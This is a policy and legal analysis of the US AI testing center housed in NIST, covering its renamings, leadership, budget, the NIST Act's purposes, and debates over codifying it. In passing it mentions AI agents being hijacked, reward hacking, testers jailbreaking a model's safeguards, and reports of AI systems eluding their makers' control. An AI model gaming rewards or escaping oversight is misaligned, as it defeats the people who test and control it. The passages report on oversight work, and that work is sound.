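# How NIST's founding law shapes an AI safety body housed inside it

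## NIST and the AI testing center inside it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory, part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. Its staff maintain the national standards for weights and measures, calibrate instruments, keep official time and sell reference materials, which are samples of known composition that other laboratories use to check their results. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) mentions other NIST work on radio reception in the 1920s, a standard for DNA profiling, closed captioning for television and a study of why the World Trade Center buildings failed. At the end of 2024 NIST had about 3,400 employees and a slightly larger number of guest researchers, students and postdocs,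 on campuses in Maryland and Colorado.

A NIST standard can be a physical reference or a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as encrypting a file. Most of the documents are voluntary for private companies, which adopt them because customers or government buyers expect it, or because everyone gains when products work together. NIST is non-regulatory, meaning it generally has no authority to make binding rules for private parties, compel information from them or punish them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards that carmakers must meet. NIST can take measurements and publish them, but it has to leave binding requirements to other bodies.

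Since November 2023 NIST has also housed a small office that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The office has had three names in three years and is referred to here as "the center." The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names its early leaders, including Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the center into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the end of September 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

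The 2025 change altered the center's job more than the 2026 one, which left it the same on paper. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, from June 2025, set out a new list of six tasks. The center's current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats that list almost word for word, but it replaces "AI" with "SI" and is vaguer about which part of NIST will help.

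### What the center does

The center's best-known work is testing models before their developers release them. It does this under voluntary agreements, so developers have no legal duty to take part. The evaluations concentrate on what the task list calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the work of several teams. A cyber team measures how well models find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, using both automated tests and human experts who work alongside the model. A chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks for models that predict or design biological molecules. Another team works on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It studies agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent's behavior, and reward hacking, in which a system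 earns a good score without doing what its designers wanted.

Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can decline to sign one or ignore what the testers find. Other parts of the government can ignore the findings too. The main complaint in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* is that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the center, even though it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

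The center also writes guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by the end of March 2026 on a draft about how to test language models so that others can trust and repeat the results. In October 2026 NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents go rogue. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes these practices as also voluntary. Another draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

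A third line of work compares American models with foreign ones, in practice Chinese ones. The center has assessed several models from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai. Its task list also includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, tracking how widely other countries adopt foreign AI, and reporting on the state of international competition. The last item on the list, which has little to do with testing, is to represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

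These tasks serve two aims. One is a safety mission to find and reduce serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control, even when this hurts developers. The other is a competitiveness orientation, in which officials choose and judge work by how it affects the market position of American industry. The same work often serves both aims, since a company benefits from learning that its model is easy to hijack. The aims conflict when a finding would delay a release or embarrass an American developer.

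The center's own summaries emphasize competitiveness. In a March 2026 briefing (NIST, 2026), its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that others adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Neither these areas nor the list of six tasks includes loss of human control. The center's daily work is somewhat broader than either list, as its research on reward hacking shows.

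According to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated June 26, asked the White House about reports of such an order. The center has still published some work since then, including an August assessment of a Z.ai model. NIST's running list of the center's output also includes the October practices, the uplift draft, and a joint exercise with the British government's AI Security Institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, is therefore too broad in describing the center as having stopped publishing its research. But in the list's 2026 entries, the models that the center assessed on its own are all Chinese.

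### Who runs it, and with what money

Formally, the center's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president. NIST describes the center as a research unit "reporting directly to the NIST Director". The Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but nothing in this arrangement makes it independent of anyone above it.

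NIST's director is now also the center's acting director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as the center's director, and removed him within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the removal came after the White House learned he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a legal fight. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became the center's acting director. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its own 18th director two weeks earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Commerce's statement that he would "continue to oversee" the center. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The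 center still had no permanent director in early November.

The center's informal chain of command differs from the formal one and has been moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with Senator Budd's decision to address his June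 letter about the center's publications to Kratsios and Cairncross, who are both outside the formal chain between the center and the president.

The center is tiny relative to what it is supposed to measure. It gets $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer puts its 2026 total at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the center is spreading over two years. The British institute has about eight times the smaller figure, or almost six times the larger one, which implies a budget of somewhere between $80 million and $90 million. It also has more than three times the staff. The center has six teams and offices in Washington and San Francisco, and as of September 30, 2026, none of the teams was hiring. Kratsios, a member of the administration, told a House hearing in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources"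 (FedScoop, 2026).

### What it means to write an office into law

A federal agency usually has an organic statute, the law that creates it and states its purposes and powers. NIST's is the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act, the 1901 law as amended, and much of it concerns the strength of American industry. The center has no statute of its own. The administration wanted such an office, and the Department of Commerce set it up inside NIST by executive action, using powers and money the department already had.

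The executive branch can set up an office quickly, which matters in a field that changes every few months, but it can undo that decision just as quickly. A new Secretary can rename the office, change its work, merge it with another office or close it without a vote in Congress. Codifying the office means establishing it in an act of Congress, after which no president or Secretary can lawfully abolish it unless Congress changes the law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a bill to codify the center cleared the House Science Committee in June 2026.

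The institute survived when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. A more serious danger came a month later, with reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for anyway". That turned out to be wrong, but the reasoning was sound enough, since an office can continue to exist legally without the staff to do its work.

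Congress normally authorizes an office in one law, which establishes it and may name a sum it could receive, and then provides the money separately through appropriations, usually a year at a time. The center already receives appropriations, though no law codifies its duties. Congress can also authorize a generous sum and then appropriate only a fraction of it. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for the center. The narrower bill that the Science Committee approved would authorize only $20 million because, according to Transformer, a House procedural rule holds such bills to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Under either bill, Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the center could spend it.

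### Protecting the office and protecting its mission

In late 2024, trade groups whose members included Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Six months later, Lutnick announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", gave the center its new task list, and added that it would "continue to operate within NIST". If Congress had passed a one-line law requiring NIST to maintain a center for testing advanced AI, every part of that announcement would still have complied with it. The law would have kept the office open, as its supporters wanted, but would not have stopped its mission from changing.

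To protect a mission, Congress has to specify in law what officials must do. It could require the center to test for particular dangers, publish its findings, or report to Congress when a developer refuses access. These duties have to be in the statute's operative provisions, which grant powers and impose obligations. A purpose clause, which states a law's aims, can mention safety without requiring any tests. Congress could impose the duties on the director of NIST without mentioning a center, so that the testing would still be required if the center closed. A law can also protect neither the center nor its mission, for instance by merely allowing the Secretary to maintain a center.

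A law that fixes the center's mission would fix whichever one its drafters chose, and most of the disagreement about the center concerns this point. If Congress copied the present task list into a statute, it would secure the testing for biological and cyber risks, but it would also make the instruction to defend American companies against foreign regulation hard for later officials to change. Placing the center permanently under NIST's founding law might have a similar effect even if the new text didn't mention competitiveness, because the law would still contain NIST's existing purposes. It is less clear whether those purposes would have much influence in practice.

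The office's survival still matters for safety. Few people know how to test frontier models, developers take time to trust outsiders with unreleased systems, and a later Secretary could turn a surviving center back toward safety far more easily than build a new one. Transformer argues that codifying the center would help insulate it from political influence and make it easier to recruit. The point about recruitment is plausible, but insulation would take more than a law saying that the center exists. Such a law would not have kept Burns in his job or kept the center's model assessments public.

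## What NIST's founding law tells it to do

The NIST Act, chapter 7 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code (commerce and trade), states the agency's purposes in its opening section, 15 U.S.C. 271. Until 1988, that section was a single sentence renaming an older office of weights and measures. Congress added all of the section's current language about American industry in 1988, 87 years after founding the agency.

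### From measurement to competitiveness

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards with *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901). The act listed six functions: keeping the national standards, comparing other standards with them, constructing new ones, testing and calibrating measuring instruments, solving problems connected with standards, and determining physical constants and the properties of materials. It provided for a staff of 14. It stated no wider aim and did not mention competitiveness or safety.

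Governments, scientific societies, schools, companies and individuals could request the new bureau's services, and everyone except the federal and state governments had to pay. A bureau with power over companies would have had opponents. According to a history published by NIST, some people before 1901 disliked the idea of the federal government "imposing standards or anything else on industry".

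The bureau's work soon outgrew the list. When the staff took stock in 1914, they found they virtually had to rewrite the functions in the act, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards*. NIST's *The National Bureau of Standards at Mid-Century* describes how, by 1950, the bureau was working on problems as different as radio waves and the corrosion of buried gas pipelines. In July 1950 the U.S. Congress replaced the 1901 list with a broader one. Congress wanted the bureau to continue the new work it had taken on during the Second World War, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *NBS Functions Restated by Congress*. The new functions included developing methods for testing materials, mechanisms and structures, working with private organizations on codes and standard practices, and advising government agencies on technical problems. Congress also assigned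 the functions to the Secretary of Commerce instead of the bureau, and the Secretary still holds them.

By the late 1980s, Congress was worried that American manufacturers were losing to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. NIST's *New Directions* cites the video-cassette recorder, which an American company invented and Japanese companies made a commercial success. Johnson (1990), in *New Program and Directions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, blamed American companies' slowness to put new technology into their products and a lack of attention to manufacturing. Congress's trade findings, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, describe a "fundamental disequilibrium" in U.S. trade and current account balances.

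Congress responded with *Public Law 100-418* (1988), a long trade law. Its part on NIST, the Technology Competitiveness Act, gave the bureau its present name, the purposes in section 271 and a new list of functions, with assistance to industry at the top. Smaller edits to the 1950 list also shifted it toward industry. Advising government agencies became advising "government and industry". Inventing devices for the government's special needs became inventing measurement devices for national needs and, when appropriate, promoting their transfer to the private sector. Johnson describes four new programs that NIST received, including one that set up regional centers to bring automated manufacturing to small and mid-sized firms and another that helped companies turn scientific discoveries into products. Congress did shield some older protective work by barring NIST's first reorganization plan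 from changing its centers for fire research and building technology.

House and Senate negotiators wrote in their conference report on the bill that the new wording significantly expanded NIST's role as the government's lead laboratory for industrial quality and competitiveness, while keeping the measurement mission. They said they had deliberately described NIST's general authority in very broad language to avoid ruling out work that they could not foresee but that would be in the national interest. Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is a fair example of such work. Both sides of the present argument can cite the report, because it is good evidence that Congress wanted NIST to favor competitiveness but did not want this aim to confine the agency.

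### Where safety appears in the purposes

Section 271 begins with seven findings, most of them about manufacturing and commerce. Congress found, for example, that measurements and standards help American companies "compete strongly in world markets", and that the government should maintain a laboratory to help companies use new technologies. Safety appears in the fourth finding, that scientific progress, public safety and product compatibility also depend on precise measurement methods and standards.

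Congress then listed four purposes. The first is to rename and restructure the bureau so that it can do more for "the competitiveness of American industry", while it remains the lead national laboratory for measurements, calibrations and quality assurance techniques. Congress put "public safety" last among the things these techniques support, after commerce, technological progress, and better products and manufacturing. The other three purposes are to help companies profit from advanced technology, to advance research that they can put to commercial use, and to strengthen manufacturing through shared risks and skills.

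Safety is therefore one of NIST's statutory purposes, but a subordinate one. Congress wanted NIST to do more for competitiveness, and it treated safety as one of several benefits of a function NIST already performed. Both mentions of safety also connect it with measurement. This suits much of the center's work, since testing how far a model can help someone make a biological weapon measures a risk to public safety. The wording gives less support for telling a developer to delay a release, because that goes beyond measuring.

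The purposes in section 271, including the first, still have some legal effect because Congress tied NIST's general power to them in the next section. The first purpose can be read as mostly history, since NIST and Congress finished renaming and restructuring the bureau decades ago, and courts generally use a purpose clause to interpret a law's other provisions, not as a source of duties.

### What section 272 authorizes

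Section 272 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". It then lists 13 functions. The first is to assist industry in developing technology and procedures that improve quality, modernize manufacturing and bring new products to market faster. The Secretary "is authorized" to carry out these functions but is not required to.

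The same permission covers safety work. An official who had to defend a safety test could cite the mentions of public safety in section 271 and two of the functions in section 272: developing methods for testing "systems" and advising government and industry on technical problems. Section 272 also lists 32 specific activities that NIST may undertake, including studying computer systems and their use in controlling machinery, and investigating radiation and ways to protect people from it. The Act therefore explicitly includes research on a hazard as well as help for industry. The 1988 negotiators noted that the radiation item mostly restated existing authority and did not affect the jurisdiction of agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. The last item on the list allows similar activities that the director considers appropriate.

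In January 2017 Congress added another role through the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act. The Secretary, again acting through the director, may now serve as the president's main adviser on standards policy related to the country's "technological competitiveness and innovation ability". The director can also advise a president about safety standards, but the only advisory role Congress spelled out concerns competitiveness.

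Two less prominent provisions probably affect NIST's daily work more than the adviser clause does. The 2017 law also required NIST to prepare a strategic plan for its laboratories that expands commercial and industrial applications and documents any benefits of its research for the competitiveness of industry and other interested parties. It did not require NIST to document benefits for safety. The second provision, Section 278 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, establishes a visiting committee of at least nine members, a majority of whom must come from American industry, to review NIST's policy, organization, budget and programs. The committee can only make recommendations, and its members must also be eminent in fields such as research, labor or the environment. Still, officials who must document competitiveness benefits and regularly explain their work to a panel drawn mostly from industry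 have reasons to favor work that industry values.

Section 272 also specifies who exercises these powers. The 1988 version let the Secretary act through the director "and, if appropriate, through other officials". Congress deleted the quoted words in 2007, so the Secretary can now act only through the director. Section 272 gives no role to the president's science adviser or the National Cyber Director, the two White House officials to whom the center's senior staff have reportedly been moving. However, it does not prevent the Secretary or the director, either of whom the president can replace, from taking their advice.

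### Why NIST is non-regulatory

Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* reprints an agency description of NIST as "a nonregulatory Federal agency". The law's sections on NIST's purposes, functions and regulations do not use that description, and they contain no general ban on regulating. NIST is non-regulatory mainly because Congress did not give it general power over private parties.

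The service model of 1901 is still in the law. Section 273 lists the governments, institutions, companies and individuals for whom NIST may work, and still refers to "requests for the services" of the agency. A company on the list is a customer and can choose not to request those services. The list now also includes international organizations and the governments of friendly countries.

Section 277 directs the Secretary to make regulations, but those it names concern fees, the tolerances that standards must meet when someone submits them for verification, the sealing of standards, and the handling of money. The Secretary may also regulate "such other matters as he may deem necessary for carrying this chapter into effect". Congress has not changed this wording since 1901, except for the title of the official in charge.

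The last phrase of section 277 probably doesn't allow the Secretary to make frontier AI developers submit their models for testing. Regulations under the section must carry out the NIST Act, and the Act's AI provisions provide for voluntary standards and a voluntary framework. The section also sets no penalty for violations, and the matters it names are all details of running a measurement laboratory. The Secretary could more realistically use the section to set fees or procedures for developers who choose to have NIST test a model.

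A separate law on weights and measures gives NIST's director a narrow power to make enforceable rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules and regulations*, the director makes the rules for enforcing that law and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. NIST can therefore hold regulatory authority when Congress grants it for a particular subject.

The NIST Act also contains some explicit limits. In 2014 Congress told NIST to support voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. In this work, the director may not require specific solutions or products, or require companies to design technology in a particular way. Federal, state and local agencies may not use the information that companies share for this work to regulate anyone. This gives companies one less reason to withhold information, but it also makes the information less useful to regulators.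 Both limits apply only to the infrastructure standards, so they don't restrict AI testing in general.

Congress could amend the NIST Act to include a power to compel AI testing, and there is no general ban it would have to repeal first. The amendment would have to specify which companies it covered, what they had to provide and what would happen if they refused.

### The AI provision

Congress added section 278h-1, on standards for artificial intelligence, through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. As printed in the U.S. Code, the section's first subsection uses the word "shall" to give NIST a four-part mission: advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI; support the development of a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI systems; support standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI; and support standards and guidelines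 for testing AI data and applications for bias.

The AI section requires NIST to take part in developing AI standards, both to promote trustworthy systems and to ensure that standards are fit for purpose and come from transparent processes "open to all stakeholders". It does not mention competitiveness. The center's current task list, however, includes helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, a goal closer to section 271 and the 2017 adviser clause than to the AI section. A Secretary might pursue both goals at once, for example by promoting a good American safety standard abroad. But anyone who argues that NIST's founding law makes competitiveness the main aim of its AI work has to explain why Congress did not mention it in the section written specifically for AI.

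The section does not define "trustworthy" either. Congress told the director to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and named 12 of them: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. Safety has no priority over the others. The director defines it in collaboration with other public and private organizations, and could include catastrophic misuse or limit the term to ordinary product failures.

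These definitions must appear in a voluntary risk management framework, which also has to cover how to develop trustworthy systems, assess them and mitigate their risks. The framework cannot require the use of specific technology products. NIST published it in January 2023, about two years after the law passed, as Congress had asked. Federal News Network described it as non-binding and not specific to any industry. The director has to update it periodically, but Congress did not say how often.

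The law permits but does not require the activities closest to the center's work. The director "may" support research, best practices and voluntary standards on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their security, their "control" and their ability to withstand attacks. The director may also support work on auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for safety assurance, and on any other area the director considers critical to trustworthy AI. In August 2022 Congress added permission to set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for testing a technology, including ones for studying what may cause AI systems to fail, malfunction or come under attack.

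These provisions already give most of the center's technical work a solid legal basis. Research on agent hijacking fits the language about attacks, and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities fit the language about safety assurance. Loss of human control fits less clearly. The word "control" could cover it, but Congress listed the word among engineering properties without explaining it.

Most of the section concerns research and standards, but the testbeds clause and the general functions in section 272 largely answer the objection that the law does not cover testing one company's unreleased model for national security officials. NIST may also enter into cooperative research agreements, and a developer that has agreed to a test has little reason to challenge it in court.

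The basis for the center as an institution is much weaker. Section 278h-1 does not create an office, and NIST could assign the required work to any of its laboratories. Congress authorized $64 million for all of NIST's work under the section in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025. It set no amount for later years, though the duties continue.

### What the law leaves open for an AI safety office

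The NIST Act requires very little of an AI safety office. NIST must keep working on AI standards and keep its risk framework up to date, and a small staff could do both without testing any frontier models. A Secretary who disliked a required subject, such as bias, could not lawfully remove it from the mission, but could comply while doing very little, because the duty is only to "support the development" of standards.

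NIST's existing duty to inform Congress could matter more for oversight of the center than the AI provision. Section 278i requires NIST's director to keep the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee "fully and currently informed" about all of the agency's activities. These include the center's tests, even when the administration does not publish the results. The duty has no deadline or prescribed format, and it does not extend to the public. Section 272 allows, but does not require, NIST to publish data that are important to science, industry or the general public and are not available elsewhere. The administration's reported order in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments would therefore not have violated section 272.

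The Act permits far more than it requires, and what it permits covers most of what either administration has wanted from the center. Testing American models before release fits the AI provision. Assessing Chinese models fits the general authority to test systems and serves the purpose of helping American companies compete. Opposing foreign regulation of American technology has a weaker basis, because it isn't measurement and often isn't standards work. A Secretary would probably have to defend it by citing the competitiveness purpose and the adviser role.

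The biggest gap is the lack of a rule for resolving conflicts between the two aims. Suppose the center found that an American model was much better than its Chinese rivals at helping a novice make a pathogen. Publishing the finding could serve public safety but hurt an American company. Sections 271 and 272 mention both interests and put more weight on competitiveness, while section 278h-1 puts the weight on trustworthiness, but none of them has a rule for choosing between the two. These sections also don't protect the center's head from dismissal for making the wrong choice. The director of NIST and the Secretary of Commerce would decide, and the Act would allow them to publish the finding or withhold it.

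## Four views on writing the center into law inside NIST

Codifying the center has wide support, and the House Science Committee approved its bill unanimously in June 2026. The groups asking Congress for a law range from software trade associations to organizations that campaign on the dangers of AI, but they want different things from it. Some expect a statute to protect the center's safety work. Others fear that a permanent place inside NIST and the Commerce Department would make a focus on competitiveness hard for later officials to change. A third view is that helping American companies compete is the center's proper job, and a fourth is that the center's legal home matters less than who directs it and what powers it has. The same organization often makes more than one of these arguments.

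### A statute would protect the safety work

The push for a law began when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. In July 2024, 50 groups signed a letter asking the Senate Commerce Committee to authorize the institute within NIST. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a policy group, backed the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies on AI policy, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The signers argued that authorizing the institute in law would ensure that companies of all sizes and other interested parties "continue to have a voice" in developing standards.

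Part of the case for writing the center into law is that an office without a statute is easy to close. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to codify it in 2024. In February 2025, when people were worried about the institute's fate under the new administration, he promised another (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). The institute survived, but supporters can point to a similar body that did not.

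The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created without a statute in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions. A departmental memo dissolved the board in January 2025, during its investigation into Salt Typhoon, a breach of telecommunications companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, has a statute and has lasted about sixty years under both parties. The post also cites a Supreme Court decision from the summer of 2026 that, by its account, ended removal protections for agency officials. It concludes that existence by statute is "pretty much the only durability Congress can still confer".

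The post discusses bodies that investigate incidents, not the center, and its two examples can't show how much a statute contributes. The transportation board also has subpoena power and funding that Congress wrote into law. Still, the end of the cyber board is good evidence that an administration can very easily close an office like the center.

Supporters also have reasons for housing the center in NIST. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) points to NIST's work on facial recognition. Since 2017, NIST has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, so that buyers can compare them. A testing body inside NIST could do the same for frontier models. Brookings wants Congress to authorize the body permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan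 technical experts.

NIST's lack of regulatory power is an advantage in this argument, because a developer risks less by showing an unreleased model to a laboratory that cannot fine it or block the release. The Federation of American Scientists mentions this lack of power together with NIST's long history of working with the private sector. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That November the institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers had used publicly available "jailbreak" methods to get around the model's safeguards. So an office inside NIST has published an unwelcome finding about an American company's product, though under the previous administration.

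The supporters don't all mean the same thing by safety. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, described the center's job broadly, as measuring the "risks of advanced AI systems", in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). Brookings wanted the agency to focus on "specific, realistic risks", such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and dismissed the danger of out-of-control AI as speculative and distracting. That judgment looks worse since September 2026, when Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact after what ABC News calls "alarming reports" of AI systems eluding their makers' control. A law that followed Brookings' advice would protect testing for weapons and cyber risks but could easily leave out loss of human control.

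Carvao's *From safety to secure innovation* makes a more conditional case. It calls on Congress to authorize and fund the center permanently, but also to codify a mission that reflects a broader set of stakeholders.

### A statute inside NIST would entrench competitiveness

Two unnamed sources told Transformer that, during the House Science Committee's discussions, some lawmakers had considered putting the center in the Department of Energy, State or War instead of NIST. Transformer attributes this to the Commerce Department's primary mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", which could sometimes conflict with the center's priority of ensuring safety. Despite these doubts, the committee voted unanimously to codify the center, in a bill that also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST.

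Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, wrote *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) in response to the center's renaming that June, which made it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. She contrasts this with the earlier institute's plan to work with universities and civil society as well as companies. But she writes that a tension between serving industry and serving everyone else "was always present" because NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Under Biden, she adds, getting NIST to act on the concerns of academics and civil society was already "an uphill battle".

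Her main example is a public workshop in November 2023, NIST's first gathering to plan the institute. The proposed working groups included one on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to address civil society's concerns, such as bias and discrimination, in all the groups. NIST did not do so, and the society and technology group became a group on safety and security.

This example supports the argument in that it predates Trump's return to office, which suggests that NIST itself was part of the problem. But it also weakens the argument, because safety and security, not competitiveness, displaced Oduro's concerns. She shows that groups outside industry had trouble influencing NIST's agenda, which is a different complaint from commercial interests crowding out tests for catastrophic risks.

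The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a much larger center, explains more clearly how the aims could conflict. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration seeks human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security together. IFP warns that these "could require conflicting policy choices", for instance if a technique that makes models more capable also makes them less safe for the public. IFP wants the government to be able to determine, among other things, how capable an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, must be before it poses an unacceptable biosecurity risk. An honest answer could cost American companies that release such models a great deal. IFP recommends more staff and money for the center but takes no position on where it should be housed.

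Neither Oduro nor IFP argues against writing the center into law. One argument for doing so is that priorities set in statute would be much harder to reverse than the task list Lutnick introduced in 2025.

The sponsors' descriptions give this fear some support. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced a bill to write the center into law in February 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, the new version reflects priorities from Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. According to the official title of the House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the center is meant to "ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. Sponsors need votes from the majority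 and a presidential signature, so it isn't surprising that they use the administration's language, but that language would remain in the law after the administration left office.

This side lacks a clear example of harm. Transformer, Oduro and IFP all describe a plausible conflict, but none documents a case in which the Commerce Department's growth mission led it to suppress a finding about an American model.

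### Competitiveness is the right orientation

Lutnick holds that a center devoted to American industry can also guard against danger. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said the renamed center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while making sure that commercial AI systems stayed secure by national security standards. On this view, testing a model for weaknesses is also a way for the government to help its developer.

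Trade associations reacted warmly. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council told CIO Dive that the continued emphasis on voluntary testing would promote American innovation and protect national security. She asked the administration and Congress to give the center and NIST the resources "to help America win the global AI race". The council had helped present the 2024 letter in favor of the Safety Institute, so it supported the office under both names and administrations.

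ARI did not think the renaming was a defeat for safety either. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He thought the new task list reflected an understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". Oduro, writing about the same announcement that month, thought the center was cutting itself off from values altogether. Carson pointed out that the center would still test American and foreign models for security risks, while Oduro was concerned about bias, discrimination and the groups that had lost influence.

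The economic reasoning for this position predates Lutnick's announcement. In their 2024 letter, the 50 groups said that many businesses had put off using AI, partly because they worried about the risks of implementing it. Most companies cannot build their own tests for an AI system. If a trusted public laboratory develops the tests, a hospital or an insurer can buy with more confidence, and developers with sound products sell more of them. Brookings likewise warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market without adequate review "is a way to scare away individual and institutional customers".

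Brookings gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security firm Enkrypt AI reported that R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code, harmful material and content related to chemical and biological risks. Brookings considers this a useful warning to businesses that were thinking of building R1 into their systems. The warning would also have helped R1's American competitors, so it served competitiveness as well as safety.

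Many supporters of the Senate bill reason like this. Cantwell said its testing would help ensure that the country "leads in AI-driven innovation and competitiveness for decades to come". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, in a collection of endorsements from the Office of Senator Todd Young, *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), mentions both reducing national security risks and promoting "trusted U.S. AI tech abroad". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says American leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted". Carson's endorsement is mostly about innovation and the global AI race. These groups may be choosing arguments they expect Congress to like, but that is also a reason to take the position seriously, because an office that industry and both parties find useful has a better chance of getting money every year.

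The argument works best when the buyer would suffer the harm. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its customers' data, but much less reason to care whether a stranger could use it to design a pathogen. Brookings accepts that companies in a hurry may neglect such dangers, and says governments are responsible for giving them the right financial incentives. But test results can change those incentives only if customers or the public can see the results.

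Lutnick's supporters reply that the center tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks on national security grounds, whatever customers want. This testing covers some of the worst harms to third parties, but not dangers the administration has left off its list. It also does not settle what should happen when a national security finding would delay an American company's release.

### Direction and authority matter more than the legal home

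A law confirming the center's place at NIST would not have given it a vote on one of the Commerce Department's biggest decisions about AI. The center already sits inside the department, but this gave it little influence when the department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The center seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little effect, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

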